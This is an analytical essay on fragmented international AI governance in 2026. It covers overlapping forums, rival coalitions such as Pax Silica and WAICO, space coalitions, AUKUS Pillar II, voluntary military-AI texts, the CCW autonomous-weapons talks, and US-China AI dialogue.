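The main argument for overlap is that one institution can succeed where another fails. Suppose three forums each have a 30% chance of agreeing on a rule for labelling AI-generated video. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The probability that two or more succeed, perhaps with rules that conflict, is about 22%. A single forum would have a 30% chance of agreeing on a rule, with no risk of a conflicting rule from another forum.

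In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) makes this argument about AI and calls the benefit "distributed resilience". When geopolitical friction blocks one path, he writes, others stay open. But friction could also make the failures coincide. If all three forums include the same two rivals, and their quarrel prevents agreement, all three will probably fail together and the chance of success will stay near 30%.

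Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude argued in 2014 that overlapping institutions might also divide the work between them, because states that belong to both must follow both sets of rules and so have an interest in making each body specialise or adjust to the other. This depends on the institutions sharing enough members. Several European states have signed both cybercrime conventions, and the two texts are largely compatible. Kazakhstan is the only member of both Pax Silica and WAICO, and it cannot do much to coordinate the other 61 members.

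The best example in AI is a set of principles that the OECD adopted in 2019. The same year, the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies that includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's text. States that belonged to both groups had carried the wording from the OECD, which does not include China, to the G20. The principles are non-binding and general enough to suit very different governments, which helps to explain why they spread so quickly.

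### One AI institution or many

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in 2020 whether the world should govern AI through one central institution. They thought a central body would have more political weight, waste less effort, reduce forum shopping and make it easier for poorer states to take part. But it could be slow to change, and it might have to weaken its rules to attract enough members. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because governments would be stuck with it.

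Governments have created more institutions, including new AI bodies at the UN, but in one case they combined the work of two. Fifteen founding members launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 to support research and practical projects. The OECD hosted its secretariat and worked on many of the same subjects. In July 2024 the two combined their AI work in a single partnership at the OECD. It had 44 member countries, which were the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

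The merger was fairly easy because the members were mostly the same and had already accepted the OECD's principles. It reduced duplication but brought in no country from outside the two groups, and China is still not a member. Two members of the merged group, Brazil and Serbia, later helped found the Chinese-led WAICO. WAICO therefore has more ties to Western-led groups than a comparison with Pax Silica alone would suggest.

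### What 1,041 policy documents have in common

Researchers at Cambridge University have compared documents from overlapping institutions to test whether the institutions are moving apart. They collected 1,041 documents on AI from eight bodies (Turobov's essay says nine but names eight). In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2024) studied 714 of these, dating from 2016 to March 2024. The OECD wrote 363, NATO 145, the WTO 143 and the UN 63.

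In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) added 327 from 2015 to 2024. The African Union supplied 99, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) 85, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) 72 and the G20 71. In both parts of the study, the researchers used a language model to help with a first round of coding by theme, then reviewed the results by hand and mapped the connections between themes and institutions.

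Turobov and colleagues found convergence, though Turobov says the prevailing view of AI politics had suggested they would find fragmentation. The four forums in the second report all gave priority to the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy, but often chose different methods. To make AI decisions transparent, for example, APEC stresses human oversight in its documents, while ASEAN stresses telling people when an AI system is involved. Turobov and colleagues call such methods "functionally equivalent" if they achieve the same result, and advise governments to stop asking partners to copy their laws.

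This is sensible advice, but the evidence for convergence is weaker than it sounds. Almost any international document on AI would discuss several of the ten themes, such as "digital economy", "international cooperation" and "AI strategy and policy". Two governments that both prioritise AI strategy may still pursue opposite strategies.

The forums disagree openly about data. APEC and the G20 want it to cross borders freely, while the African Union and ASEAN emphasise national or regional control. The researchers accept that these positions cannot fit into a single framework, yet call them functionally equivalent because each suits the members' economic circumstances. If opposite policies count as equivalent whenever each serves its members' interests, it is hard to see what would count as divergence. A company that wants to process African customers' data abroad may be unable to offer a service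 at all under one policy but not the other.

Turobov also argues that convergence will last because the institutions reached similar priorities independently. But the G20 drew its principles from the OECD's, and the institutions share many members. Indonesia, for example, belongs to ASEAN, APEC and the G20. Some of the similarity must come from the same governments repeating their positions in several institutions. That supports the idea that shared members spread rules, but it also means the eight institutions are not eight independent pieces of evidence.

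Similar wording also doesn't show that countries act similarly. The second report says that ASEAN "mandates" disclosure when an AI system affects a decision, but the text it cites is a voluntary guide. To find out whether two approaches are equivalent, researchers could check how many people rejected for loans by an algorithm in Jakarta, Nairobi and Lima learn the reason and can get the decision changed. Because the study codes documents, it can show that officials in many places worry about the same problems, but not that their countries' rules are compatible.

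### Swing states as brokers

States with ties to both sides might reduce fragmentation by acting as go-betweens. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have their own advanced technology but cannot impose rules on others.

Tran starts from the problem that even developers have difficulty explaining how a large AI model reaches its answers. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and documented procedures. The United States and China cannot reliably check each other's models or promises, so a third country with trusted institutions could certify systems for both, or translate between their rules. In Tran's view, the opacity of AI gives such countries influence they would not otherwise have.

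South Korea, Singapore and India use different strategies. South Korea delays choosing between the United States and China because either choice would be expensive. It is an American ally, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. After the American chip controls of 2022, it obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment, which gave the companies time to plan. Singapore cooperates with different powers on different subjects, and industry groups have adopted its 2019 AI governance framework as a template. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. Tran credits its 2023 G20 presidency with moving the discussion from security and precaution towards development and inclusion.

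These are good examples of states avoiding a choice, but they are weaker evidence of brokerage. South Korea won an exemption for its own companies, and Singapore and India influenced the wording of frameworks and declarations. Neither Washington nor Beijing accepted another country's certificate as proof of what its rival's AI could do in any of the three cases. Tran describes the paper as an initial exploration, and it uses terms from network theory without measuring any networks. It also includes no state that tried to be a broker and failed, so it cannot show how often the strategy works.

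South Korea's position proved fragile too. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw the waivers. Tran also counts South Korea's top-tier status in the Biden administration's chip-licensing system as partial protection, but the Trump administration had scrapped that system in May 2025.

All three countries have since joined Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology, and none has joined WAICO. They can still trade with China and talk to its regulators. But Beijing now has less reason to trust them as neutral certifiers, which was the most ambitious role Tran had in mind for them.

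### Two coalitions on the Moon

Space has had rival technology coalitions for longer than AI has. The United States and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords in October 2020, and China and Russia are recruiting partners for the International Lunar Research Station, which they plan to build at the Moon's south pole by 2035.

| | Artemis Accords | Lunar research station |
|---|---|---|
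| Led by | United States | China, with Russia |
| Members | 77 by October 2026 | 13 in July 2026 |
| What members accept | Ten published, non-binding principles for governments' civil space activities | Principles not public in detail |
| What they can gain | Chances to take part in NASA's lunar missions and Moon base | Joint scientific and engineering work on the station |
| States in both, July 2026 | Senegal, Serbia, Thailand | Senegal, Serbia, Thailand |

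The Artemis Accords cover matters such as emergency assistance, sharing scientific data and avoiding interference between missions, and they endorse the extraction of lunar resources. Any government can sign, even without a space programme. The Accords had 67 signatories in May (NASA, 2026). Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino helped take the total past 75 in September (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*), and Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). In AI, Uzbekistan belongs only to the Chinese-led coalition.

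Much of this growth came after NASA had something to offer signatories. In March 2026 it invited all 61 countries that had then signed to an event where it announced plans for a Moon base. Of the eleven countries that signed between January and mid-July, nine signed after that event and after American astronauts had flown around the Moon, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026). NASA tells new signatories that they may be able to supply instruments for the base and small satellites for its missions. The timing fits the economists' view that benefits attract members, though some of these countries may have already decided to sign.

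At first the two groups had no members in common. Thailand became the first country to belong to both in December 2024, eight months after signing a memorandum with China about the station, as SpaceNews reported. Senegal followed in July 2025 and Serbia a year later. All three had joined the Chinese-led project first.

None of the three countries appears to have suffered for belonging to both groups. Thailand was still in both nineteen months after signing the Accords, and Senegal was still in both after a year. According to the space news site Payload, American officials have said they are not asking countries to choose. Mike Gold, who helped write the Accords at NASA, calls it a "special victory" when a station member signs, because he sees each signature as spreading American values. No comparable Chinese statement is on record, but China has not expelled anyone.

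The two space coalitions share three members, fewer than the five or so that groups of 70 and 13 states would share if picked at random from the UN's 193 members. The AI coalitions would also share about five by chance but have only one in common, so the division in space is milder. Kazakhstan belongs to both AI coalitions, but in July it was only in the Chinese-led group in space (Universe Magazine's *56th participant* (2025) lists it among the station's members).

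Countries cooperate on missions more widely than the membership lists suggest. AIP, a federation of physics societies, notes that China's Chang'e-6 and Chang'e-7 lunar missions include instruments from France, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland. All four have signed the Accords, and none has joined the station. However, American export controls can force countries to choose between partners, which the Accords do not. The United Arab Emirates, a founder of the Accords, had planned to send a small rover on Chang'e-7, but American rules on space components reportedly blocked the plan in 2023.

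Washington has probably been more relaxed about space because signing the Accords gives a country no sensitive technology. A state that shares chips or advanced models with the wrong partner can do more damage than one that endorses two sets of principles. Even so, the Emirati rover case suggests Washington can guard the technology itself without making partners choose between groups.

Shared membership has done less to align the two programmes' rules. Payload's *ILRS Participant Thailand Poised to Join Artemis Accords* mentions that organisations in the station project are expected to support principles such as mutual consultation. The details are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether these principles conflict with those of the Artemis Accords. Both programmes also aim to operate near the lunar south pole. Thailand, Senegal and Serbia have no landers there, so only the United States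 and China can keep their landers out of each other's way.

### When small groups become large

Governments turned to small groups because large ones were slow. Abhinandan Kumar, writing for the Lowy Institute in 2026, argues that the small groups are now losing this advantage. So many have formed that their work overlaps, and governments attend more meetings and sign more statements without achieving much more. He calls this "coalition fatigue" and thinks it is worst for middle powers, which had been among the keenest supporters of small groups.

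Many of the groups have also grown or taken on more subjects. The G20 began holding leaders' summits during the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate economic policy, and has since added climate finance, health and AI to its agenda. BRICS admitted new members, including Iran and the United Arab Emirates. When its foreign ministers met in New Delhi in 2026, those two disagreed about the conflict in West Asia. The ministers could not agree on a joint statement, so India issued a chair's statement instead.

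Kumar explains the problem by counting bilateral relationships, any of which can go wrong. Four countries have six. With *n* members the number is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which grows more slowly than the exponential rate he claims, but ten countries still have 45, more than seven times as many as four countries.

One failed statement is weak evidence of a general decline, particularly since the dispute was about a war. In September 2026, BRICS leaders agreed to call for bringing agreements among some WTO members into WTO law. A large group may therefore still be useful on technology if its members do not make every agreement depend on a common position on everything else.

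Growth does not always slow a group down. The Artemis Accords went from eight signatories to 77 in six years, and new members caused few delays because signatories mostly accept a finished text, whereas BRICS ministers have to write a new text at each meeting. Among the AI coalitions, growth is more likely to slow WAICO than Pax Silica. WAICO's Council will have to take decisions for 38 signatories, including Iran, Brazil and Pakistan, while most of Pax Silica's members have so far only had to sign a page of shared intentions.

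## Military coalitions and the reactions of rivals

While a state left out of a trade deal loses sales, one left out of a military alliance may conclude that the alliance is arming against it. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have shared military technology under the AUKUS pact since 2021. Larger groups of governments have signed voluntary rules on military AI, and in November 2026 the parties to a UN weapons convention agreed in Geneva to start drafting an international text on autonomous weapons. This record is mainly evidence about great-power stability, but it is hard to interpret because China, Russia and the United States were building autonomous weapons before any of these arrangements existed.

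### The security dilemma

A state that strengthens its defences can make its neighbours less safe, even if it has no plan to attack anyone. The neighbours arm in response, and the state ends up with more to fear than before. Jervis (1978) gives the standard account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article on his work, explains how the problem can draw states with compatible goals into competition and even war.

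Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether other states can tell a defensive force from an offensive one.

| | Defence has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others can tell the forces apart | Safest case | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but an aggressor may still win |
| The forces look alike | States misread each other but can still protect themselves | Most dangerous case |

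Military AI does badly on the second condition because the same recognition software can guide an interceptor or a strike drone, and an update that changes its use would not show up in satellite images. It is less clear whether military AI meets the first condition. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine hold off Russian armour, but a large enough swarm might also help an attacker overwhelm air defences.

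How much an alliance gains from arming depends heavily on its rival's reaction. Suppose two rivals each want 10 units of weapons plus half of whatever the other has, so both settle at 20. One of them then forms an alliance, which wants 20 units plus half of the rival's total. After each side responds to the other, the alliance settles at about 33 and the rival at about 27, so the alliance has added 13 units for a lead of 7. If each side wanted nine-tenths of the other's total instead of half, both would start at 100, and forming the alliance would take them to about 153 and 147. The alliance would then have added 53 units for a lead of 5. In the first example, if the rival had already fixed its plans at 20, the alliance would stop at 30, with a lead of 10.

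An outside observer sees only the totals, so when both sides grow, the observer cannot tell whether one provoked the other or both are following plans they made years earlier.

### How an alliance can calm a rivalry or inflame it

The usual argument for a technology alliance is deterrence. If the members can find submarines or shoot down missiles more reliably together, an attack on any of them looks less promising. Common rules of use can also reassure rivals. If a rival knows that every member requires an officer to approve a strike, it has less reason to fear that a machine will start a war by mistake. A state that supplies its allies' technology can also restrain them. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop working towards nuclear weapons, and both depended too heavily on the United States to refuse.

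The same alliance can start the spiral in the arithmetic above. It can also push its members to field systems before testing them properly, because each fears that the other side will field them first. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" between responsible limits and the fear of falling behind.

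Mismatched crisis procedures among allies get less attention. If one ally lets software open fire on incoming drones and another requires human approval, a rival that meets their joint patrol cannot know which rule applies, and calling one ally's government may not stop the other's weapons from firing.

| What to check | If the alliance steadies relations | If it unsettles them |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's arms programmes | They stay on their earlier trend | They rise above it soon after the alliance acts, especially in the weapons it affects |
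| Testing | Members hold back systems that fail | Members shorten or waive tests and cite the rival as the reason |
| Close encounters | They become rarer or end faster | They last longer because allies respond differently |
| Allies' behaviour | A member drops a risky plan at a partner's request | A member takes risks it used to avoid |

We can learn almost nothing from the absence of war about whether military coalitions stabilise the international order, since wars between great powers are rare with or without an alliance. Most of the evidence that would help, such as test records and reports of near misses, is secret.

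### AUKUS Pillar II

The better-known part of AUKUS, Pillar I, will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers AI and autonomous systems, quantum technology, cyber, undersea systems, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare. It is meant to let three armed forces that already trust each other develop and use these technologies together.

The public results of AUKUS Pillar II up to 2025 were mostly trials. In April 2023 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States used a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles to detect and track military targets in England. They retrained the AI models during flight and swapped models between countries. That December their defence ministers announced common algorithms for processing sonar data on P-8A patrol aircraft and a plan for three radars to track objects in deep space, the first of them in Western Australia. In November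 2024 the three countries agreed to hold up to six hypersonic flight tests by 2028, with $252 million in funding.

A shared sonar algorithm could help a good deal in hunting submarines. But the list is short for a partnership between three of the world's most capable armed forces, and most of it consists of trials and plans.

The export-licence reforms were probably the most solid achievement, though they took almost three years. American law had required a licence to export much military technology, even to close allies. Since September 2024, approved companies and agencies in the three countries have been able to trade most of it without one. Australia's government estimated that the exemption would cover more than 70% of the licensed defence exports it received from the United States. The exemption excludes a list of especially sensitive technologies, and critics complained that the list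 included some of the work Pillar II was set up to do.

The reform made trade easier within the coalition but made some transfers to outsiders harder, which is a sign of fragmentation. Congress allowed the exemption only if Australia and Britain had export controls comparable to America's, so Australia created new offences for passing controlled technology to many foreign nationals, even within Australia.

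Changes of government and policy also caused delays. In April 2024 the AUKUS defence ministers said they were considering Japan as a partner on individual projects, but by the end of that year Japan had done little more than observe an exercise with uncrewed vessels. The Pentagon began a review of the whole pact in June 2025 and finished it in December.

The day after AUKUS was announced, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that it damaged regional peace and intensified the arms race. China then took its complaint to the International Atomic Energy Agency, arguing that the submarine deal undermined the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. In February 2022 it joined Russia in a statement of serious concern about the pact. When the partners mentioned Japan in 2024, Beijing again warned against exclusive groups and confrontation between blocs. Nearly all of these objections concerned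 the submarines or the alliance itself rather than algorithms or radars.

These are words, which governments use for many purposes. China's official defence budget gives a rough check on its actions.

| Year | Announced growth in China's defence budget |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 8.1% |
| 2019 | 7.5% |
| 2020 | 6.6% |
| 2021 | 6.8% |
| 2022 | 7.1% |
| 2023–2025 | 7.2% a year |

AUKUS began in September 2021, and growth in China's official defence budget afterwards stayed within its earlier range. This doesn't rule out a reaction, because the official budget leaves out a good deal of military spending, and a government can shift money towards anti-submarine weapons without changing the total. But several of the programmes that worry Washington most are older than the pact. In the summer of 2021, China tested a hypersonic glider that travelled most of the way round the world.

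There is no good evidence that AUKUS Pillar II made China arm faster or that it deterred China. Nobody outside Beijing can identify anything China decided against because the three members shared sonar software. Pillar II has delivered so little hardware that it probably hasn't had much effect in either direction.

### Voluntary rules on military AI

Two other coalitions tried to settle how armed forces should use AI. One formed around the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The other was the REAIM summit series itself, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The Declaration was an American text that other states could endorse, while each REAIM summit produced a new document.

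| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM "Call to Action", The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 version | 47 at first, 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM "Blueprint for Action", Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM "Pathways to Action", A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | No | No |

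Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) gives the early total for the Declaration, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives the later one. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, compares the three summit texts. Russia and India did not endorse the Declaration either.

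The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists all 45 endorsers of the latest text. They include Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and Ukraine, which is at war. Kenya and Pakistan also helped found China's AI organisation, WAICO, so this list overlaps with WAICO's membership more than Pax Silica's does. Russia, India and Israel did not endorse the text, nor did Poland or the three Baltic states.

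The Declaration's ten measures covered matters such as testing, training and accountability. The February 2023 version also included a call for states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that 47 states endorsed in November left this out. The Seoul text included a similar line, but the A Coruña text did not. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, since every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

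Support for REAIM fell for at least two reasons. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the 2026 text, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable with its more concrete policies. That fits Barrett's finding that agreements gain members by requiring little of them. Delegates also said that tension between the United States and Europe made some states reluctant to sign anything jointly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* reports that the United States and China both sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul.

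The Declaration's endorsers held their first full meeting in March 2024, where they planned three working groups and divided the chairs among the United States and four partners, including Austria and Canada. The process stopped after the American administration changed, according to Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy. The United States had written the Declaration, promoted it and hosted its endorsers, and the coalition, much like the Clean Network, did not survive the American government's loss of interest.

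There is little evidence that either set of texts led an armed force to change a weapon or a procedure. The United States had adopted ethical principles for military AI in 2020 and updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a few weeks before it launched the Declaration. The Declaration mostly offered other states what the Pentagon already required of itself. A ready-made list may well have been useful to a smaller military with no policy of its own, but a government that signed it and later adopted a policy might have written the same policy anyway. Under the texts, states are asked to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security", so outsiders have little to check.

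REAIM's most traceable effect was at the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 resolution called for a three-day exchange among states in Geneva in June 2026. This is one of the better examples of a small group bringing a subject to a universal body, though the outcome was a call for more meetings.

### The autonomous-weapons talks before November 2026

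An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the parties set up a formal expert group in 2016. REAIM and the Political Declaration followed in 2023.

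The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) decides by consensus, so any member can block its work. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, still warned that no part had reached consensus until every part had. On 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the group agreed on "elements" for a future instrument. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirm that the laws of war apply, require human judgement and control, and list ways to reduce risk and assign responsibility.

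Reaching this result required a less substantial text. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The American delegate called the result a "collective success" and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. The Russian delegate said there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

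### Whether the coalition texts prepared the Geneva decision

The September elements and the coalition texts share a lot of vocabulary, which could suggest that the coalitions made the elements easier to agree on. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026, also linked it to REAIM, as he was an ambassador of the Netherlands, one of REAIM's two founders.

But at that September session the American, British and South Korean delegates, whose governments had done most to promote the coalition texts or signed them early, mentioned neither REAIM nor the Declaration. India's ambassador traced the elements to eleven guiding principles that the CCW parties had adopted in 2019, one of which called for operating weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. The Declaration's wording, reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible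 Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, is "a responsible human chain of command and control". The coalition seems to have borrowed from the Geneva talks.

The coalitions may still have helped officials from smaller states to learn the subject. Nobody has shown that they changed a vote.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that in October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed holding 25 days of negotiations on AI weapons in 2027 and producing a draft protocol that year. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the CCW committee, suggested thirty days spread over 2027 and 2028, and that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the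 subject on 29 October.

Supporters were in the majority, although the counts measure different things. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). During the conference, the group counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one.

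The 128 parties to the convention met from 16 November. Løvold, who openly wants a treaty, gives the fullest account of the meeting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia began by blocking the agenda. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday delegates considered a "framework protocol", which few of them could explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions" but no longer a commitment to a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to that wording too, and it was removed by half past three.

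The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028. They will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told AFP, in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), that the work should sort out which weapons existing law already forbids and which ones states can regulate instead. That would be useful, and the agreement is more than the previous ten years had produced, but the consensus rule leaves Russia and the United States with a veto at every later step.

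### Did voluntary rules give the great powers a way out?

A government that dislikes binding rules can cite a voluntary text as evidence that it is already acting. The United States favoured voluntary norms in Geneva and had written the best-known set. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that it used them to avoid binding rules, but three things count against this.

Russia was the more stubborn opponent in the final hours, and it had signed none of the coalition texts. It argued that existing law is enough, a position that does not depend on REAIM. The United States had let the Declaration lapse and had refused to sign in A Coruña nine months earlier, so by November it was hardly using either as a substitute for a treaty. Nor did signing a voluntary text make treaty supporters give up. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed "Pathways to Action" and also belonged to the group of seven.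 Austria had also agreed to chair one of the Declaration's working groups.

The consensus rule explains the result better than REAIM or the Declaration does, because Russia and the United States would have had the same vetoes, and much the same reasons to use them, without either initiative. *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* described militaries as already racing for advantage in 2023, with robotic vehicles in use in Ukraine. By 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross was calling autonomous weapons a reality in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. The voluntary texts did not cause that race or visibly slow it.

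Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. In September, South Korea, India, South Africa and Russia had warned against moving the subject to other forums. Their motives differed, since South Africa wanted negotiations to begin and Russia did not.

Governments have negotiated a weapons ban outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) before. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, a group of willing governments wrote their own treaty within about a year. More than 160 states joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. The coalition changed national practice, with members destroying tens of millions of stockpiled mines.

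The landmine treaty held less well where members feared an attack. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would face the same difficulty from the start, because both armies in Ukraine already depend on drones and have a strong reason to make them work when the other side jams the operator's signal.

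## Whether coalitions help or hinder agreement between rivals

American and Chinese officials discussed the dangers of AI in September and November 2026, while each government was building a coalition without the other. Supporters of coalitions expect a group with common rules and scarce technology to get better terms from a rival than any member could get alone, while critics expect the rival to conclude that the group wants to contain it and to offer less. The evidence is thin because the older of the two AI coalitions, Pax Silica, is only a year old.

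### Leverage or hardening

In the leverage sequence, a coalition first agrees on rules among its members and gains control of something the rival wants, such as a chokepoint. It then offers access in return for limits on how the rival uses the technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a version of this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his version, democracies would secure the AI supply chain, get ahead, and share the benefits with a growing group of supporters until their rivals did better by joining than by competing.

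The hardening sequence starts the same way, but the rival treats the coalition as a threat and builds its own. Each side makes promises to its partners, who may object to any later compromise. Coalition work also takes up officials' limited time, leaving less for universal bodies, where the rivals would otherwise meet.

| What to check | If coalitions create leverage | If coalitions harden positions |
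|---|---|---|
| Before talks | The coalition settles common rules | Each side commits its partners to opposing positions |
| After a new step by the coalition | The rival asks for terms | The rival cancels meetings or narrows the agenda |
| Content of a deal | Access to technology in return for limits on its use | General statements or nothing |
| Universal bodies | Members take the coalition's rules there | Members stop taking proposals there |

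A coalition's action can be followed by deadlock and later by agreement in the same dispute. In December 1979 NATO decided to place new intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe and offered Moscow talks about limiting them. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the missiles began to arrive. Four years later, the superpowers signed a treaty abolishing all their land-based missiles of that range. Someone judging NATO's policy in 1984 would have seen only a hardening of the Soviet position. The treaty doesn't prove that the policy worked, because Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, might have wanted a deal anyway.

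### The talks of autumn 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Seven governments found Pax Silica |
| July 2026 | China and 28 other countries found WAICO |
| About 20 September | American and Chinese trade negotiators discuss AI in New York |
| 25–26 September | The two governments announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| By 16 November | Ten governments sign the San Francisco Declaration |
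| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, and new American limits on rented chips take effect |

The New York talks were mainly about trade. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. China's commerce ministry called them the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), but officials had already met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

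In New York, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments confirmed plans for an incident channel and for faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

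Trump's public position was much less cooperative. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and called the Justice Department America's guardrail.

Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods for testing AI and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States and nine partners then signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* records a reporter asking whether China would raise the declaration with Trump.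 Mao would not say whether it was on the agenda, but she called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said that countries should not form "exclusive groupings". She also promoted a summit of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents, which she said would be the first of its kind.

Trump and Xi met three days later. *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, says that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always stay under human control. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (BigGo Finance, 2026) says that the two leaders agreed to set basic safeguards and keep their trade truce. The American side added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained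 how that would work. The Chinese report mentions neither the military understanding nor the incident channel.

Chinese state media were harsher than the ministry. Science and Technology Daily published its attack on the Declaration six days after the summit.

### Why the timing proves little

The strongest prediction of the hardening sequence was that China would cancel the talks, but they went ahead in November. Trump was already due in Shenzhen for a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, and in September the two governments had planned for their AI dialogue to meet again by November. The Declaration cannot have caused a meeting that was already planned. China's willingness to go ahead also does not show that the Declaration did no harm. China had much to lose by cancelling over a non-binding text, because it was hosting the leaders' meeting and the talks also covered about $60 billion in tariff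 cuts.

WAICO looks like the rival coalition that the hardening sequence predicts, but China proposed it in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed. China may have been reacting to the American chip controls that began in 2022, or it may have wanted its own organisation regardless.

The one good piece of evidence for leverage is Roytburg's report that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. The United States therefore held something China wanted, but it did not trade chips for limits on AI, and it tightened its rules on the day of the Shenzhen summit. Most of this leverage also came from controls that Washington imposed itself, with Dutch and Japanese help on chipmaking machines, and Pax Silica had no common safety rules to offer China as terms.

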